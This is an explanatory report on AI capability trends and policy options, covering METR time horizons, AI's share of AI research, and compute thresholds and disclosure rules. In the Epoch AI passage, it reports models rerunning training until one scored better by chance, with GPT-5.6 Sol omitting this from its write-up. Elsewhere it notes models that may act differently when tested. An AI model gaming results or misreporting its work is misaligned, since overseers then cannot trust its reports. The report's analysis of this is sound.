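
On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the token budget. About 8% of the tasks required at least ten million tokens to solve, and some required 50 million. On public software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

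AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes an agent look less capable than it is. It also understates progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% success from about two hours to 14 hours.

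Extra compute did not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A model giving medical advice gets no feedback on whether its answer worked, unlike an agent attacking a network. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a higher average does not mean a new model is safer to rely on for a particular job.

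### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, developed the most widely used measure of AI's ability to complete long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

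A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take people two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do every task a person can do in that time. In the 2026 report, the best systems had a horizon of just over two hours at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about half a minute.

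The 2026 report rounds the 80% horizon to 30 minutes and says it had doubled about every seven months for six years. More recent progress has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The table projects the horizon at both rates, starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025.

| End of year | 80% horizon, doubling every 7 months | 80% horizon, doubling every 4 months |
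|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 2027 | 5.4 hours | 32 hours |
| 2028 | 18 hours | 256 hours |
| 2029 | 58 hours | 2,048 hours |

The slower rate matches the 2026 report's projection that AI would complete tasks lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and days by 2030. At the faster rate, by the end of 2029 AI would complete tasks that take a person a full working year.

Early results favoured the faster rate. At seven months per doubling, a 50% horizon of just over two hours in the summer of 2025 would have reached about four hours by February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and few were long enough to show its limits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR,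 had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this much too conservative.

Independent researchers have found other weaknesses in the estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this possible bias remains untested.

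The difficulty of a task for AI also does not rise evenly with the time it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons came from this easier range, which makes the later growth more impressive.

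To address the shortage of hard tasks, METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack an automatic check, so models are harder to improve at them through reinforcement learning.

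### What AI could not do in February 2026

The 2026 report listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematics and science problems that need new insight.

Models overcame the first of these limits within the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model helped solve long-open mathematical problems. The model could not have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them. Even if the proofs only recombine known ideas, many of the best human proofs do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

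Benchmark scores rose just as quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Experts cited in the 2026 report had given AI only even odds of reaching 75% by 2030 on easier problems from the same benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can learn the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and leading models scored under 1%. By autumn, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. Memorisation does not easily explain these results, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows how much the surrounding software contributes.

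The evidence on multi-day projects is more mixed. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. But the original program gives the agent an exact target, which few workplace projects have.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to measure this difference by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65%.

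In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

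Benchmark averages can hide differences even among tasks with clear answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the previous versions and found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The Epoch AI test covers one small organisation, and a model can be useful without meeting an employee's standard. But the mistakes models made in it matter beyond Epoch AI. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people. More compute can give such a model more drafts to choose from, but that will not help much if it cannot identify the best one.

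## How fast could progress become, and how can policymakers act before they know?

AI is already speeding up AI research, though probably by less than a factor of two. If the speed-up keeps growing, progress could become much faster, and policymakers might not have clear evidence of this until after it has happened. They therefore need rules that would still make sense if their best guess about the pace turned out to be wrong.

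### How the feedback loop works

A better model can help researchers build the next one sooner, and that model can help them even more. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The second would take 9.6 months, the third about 7.7, and any number of improvements would fit within five years. In practice, something would stop this acceleration from continuing indefinitely. If good ideas became harder to find, so that each improvement took 10% longer than the last, progress would slow down even with AI's help.

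Experiments, compute and human judgement could all slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A large training run takes months whether a person or an AI plans it, and a thousand AI systems doing research would have to share the same chips. Speeding up one part of the work also doesn't make the rest any faster. If writing code takes half of a project's time, a model that writes it instantly can at most double the project's speed.

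When Bengio and colleagues called this effect understudied in 2025, their main evidence was RE-Bench, an experiment by Wijk and colleagues. It gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven research engineering problems, such as making AI code run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The 2026 report describes these as two-hour and eight-hour tasks, but only the time allowed changed.

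### What AI contributes to AI research now

The engineering side has moved quickly since then. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model from a fairly vague instruction.

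Claude's research judgement is improving too. Anthropic tested whether it could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic based the 26% estimate on ratings by its own models, so the rise since March is more informative than the exact level.

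AI doing a larger share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, based on Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Both estimates can be right, because a researcher who produces twice as much may still have to wait for experiments.

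Researchers also disagree about how much more productive people must become for overall AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it was seeing, or roughly a 40-fold increase. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimates about fivefold and interprets another group's model as implying about eightfold. A doubling is close if Redwood is right, but would take a much larger change in how research works if Anthropic is.

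Epoch AI tested the hardest part, inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method.

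On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the model seems to have reached it by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its result, so models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

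This was one task, and Owen and Bye think current models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the result fits the other evidence. AI now does much of the engineering in AI research but little of the invention, and people have to check its claims. Those limits currently keep the loop slow, and nobody knows how long they will last. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

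### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 report replaced the slow, rapid and extremely rapid trajectories with four scenarios developed with the OECD. Each scenario describes what AI could do in 2030, which makes the new scenarios easier to compare with what actually happens.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with detailed prompting and review | Reliability, lasting memory and coherence on long tasks |
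| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, such as structured reasoning, using a computer and correcting its own errors | A robust ability to learn new skills |
| Progress continues | The work of an expert collaborator, including many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Independence from people's high-level direction |
| Progress accelerates | The work of a human-level remote worker, matching or surpassing people at cognitive tasks and learning on the job | Human-level skill at most physical tasks |

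The OECD gives each scenario a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft stopped getting much faster after 1960, and antibiotic discovery slowed once researchers had found the drugs that were easier to find. Computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and DNA sequencing sped up as new methods arrived. Bengio and colleagues judged all four scenarios plausible but gave no probabilities.

AI progress as of late 2026 best fits the "progress continues" scenario. AI can already do more in software and mathematics than the stall scenario describes, although progress could still stall from today's higher level. The 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in late 2030 if it doubles every seven months, or in autumn 2028 if it doubles every four. However, it covers mostly software tasks with clear goals. The slower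 scenario is still fairly accurate for work that depends on judgement, since no model in Hong's November test met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task.

AI progress shows some signs of acceleration. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which the best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. However, reasoning models arrived during the second period, so a one-time gain from a new training method could explain part of the difference. The "accelerates" scenario also requires AI to match people across nearly all cognitive work, which it does not yet do.

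### What forecasters expected

The 2026 report gives probabilities for one version of very rapid progress. In a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

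Making six years of progress in two would mean tripling the speed. On Epoch AI's index, progress since April 2024 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. This is only a rough comparison, because points on such an index need not represent equal steps in ability.

The institute also produced the FrontierMath forecast of 75% by 2030, and its experts' median forecast for 2027 was 55%. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the best score on the benchmark's first three tiers had already reached 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. This error shows that experts can be wrong by years even about a single, well-defined test, which is a reason not to build policy around their median forecast. It does not show that the 20% and 8% estimates are too low, because FrontierMath answers are easy to check and most research is not.

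### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act early may pass rules against the wrong danger, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. Evidence can also go out of date quickly. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A study that took that year to plan, run and review would describe the earlier agents when governments had to deal with the later ones.

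The measurements are also weak. A model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. Some models recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently. User reports are not a reliable substitute. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down by 19%. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

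Even a perfect measurement would describe only one moment. Bengio and colleagues wanted safeguards that take effect as capabilities rise, so that rules meant for dangerous models do not burden developers of weak ones. Someone has to decide in advance which ability should trigger which safeguard, and who checks.

### Why compute thresholds lose force

Training compute is an attractive trigger for regulation because a developer knows it before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

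Better training methods weaken a fixed limit. Suppose a certain ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today, about as much as GPT-4 used and twice the EU limit. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 2x to 6x. Over three years, the compute needed would fall as follows:

- At 2x a year, it falls 2 × 2 × 2 = 8-fold, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- At 6x a year, it falls 6 × 6 × 6 = 216-fold, to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

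Both results are below the limit, and the second is less than a hundredth of it. A new model with this ability could avoid the presumption after one year at the slower rate and after less than five months at the faster one. Four years of progress at the upper bound of 6x a year would cut compute needs about 1,300-fold, so the 2026 report understates the problem when it says they could fall 10- to 100-fold by 2030.

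Thresholds still have some use because new and poorly understood abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, which a threshold still catches. Small developers may also gain less from better methods than large ones. The European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it. But a fixed number gradually covers more models that are no longer at the frontier, while missing efficient ones that can do the same things. It also captures little of the ability that models gain from inference-time compute. A threshold therefore works better as a reason to test a model than as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

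### If-then commitments and testing before release

An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to an ability. A developer might promise that if its tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then it will add stronger protections before releasing the model. The developer doesn't have to predict when the ability will arrive.

Companies have acted on such commitments without proof of danger. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in Transformer that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because of the model's improved knowledge of biological and other weapons. OpenAI added protections to GPT-5 after the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But developers set the triggers themselves, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that there is no standard evaluation or outside verification. Developers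 under commercial pressure can also change their own rules.

Testing can also leave open whether to release a model, and two companies with similar evidence have chosen differently. The UK's AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes it as about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly less so. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from users OpenAI had not vetted.

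OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June 2026, it gave the model first to a group of "trusted partners" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). A limited preview gives people time to find problems before millions of users have access. OpenAI disclosed in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated, and the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test later confirmed this. However, OpenAI chose the partners, and a preview does not by itself set a standard that the model must meet before wider release.

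Tests before public release also come too late for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because a company can use a new model for its own research months before customers see it. If that loop is the main concern, someone has to look at how companies use their models internally.

### Transparency and faster reporting

According to CSET, evidence about this internal use depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

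The oversight and compute figures show what regular reporting could reveal. Anthropic screened more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, it used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work. Without figures from other companies, nobody can tell whether these numbers are high or low. Common definitions would also matter, since a company could raise its reported share of research that AI "leads" just by changing how it counts.

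Governments have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The EU also requires incident reports. These rules produce useful information whether progress speeds up or stalls. But they depend on regulators who can interpret what they receive, and the UN panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to do this.

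More frequent scientific reports can also shorten the delay. Bengio and colleagues added the Key Updates for this reason. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. In its July 2026 report, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities and called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommended more realistic tests, independent assessment and monitoring after release.

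The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, including the United States and China, so its findings may reach governments that would distrust a report from one country or company, but it can't make anyone act on them. Its report also shows how slowly evidence reaches policymakers. In July 2026, the panel described AI's research ability using RE-Bench results from 2024, though it called them "a floor, not a ceiling". At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

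### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating tends to favour delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while their products continued to cause harm. In AI, the companies that would face regulation also hold much of the evidence. Some risks are hard to study before they occur, so a high standard of proof would lead governments to neglect them. Casper and colleagues concluded that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their models and give outside researchers access.

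There is a reasonable case against acting early. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He objected that it focused on models' size and cost instead of how people use them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Complying with early rules can also be expensive, which favours large companies, and governments rarely repeal such rules quickly. Policymakers may also have more time than benchmarks suggest. In healthcare, AI that matches doctors in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach wide use.

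That last argument is weakest for AI research itself, where the developer is also the user and can start using a new model immediately. The case against early action also applies much more strongly to some measures than to others. A reporting rule imposes little burden and is easy to change if progress stalls. A ban or a licensing system could prevent more harm, but would do much more damage if it turned out to be a mistake. Newsom's record fits this distinction, since he signed SB 53 a year after his veto.

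According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, with a way to verify that others have done the same. The company has proposed preparing this option without using it yet. Building a verification system would take time, so governments would have to start before they knew whether they needed it.
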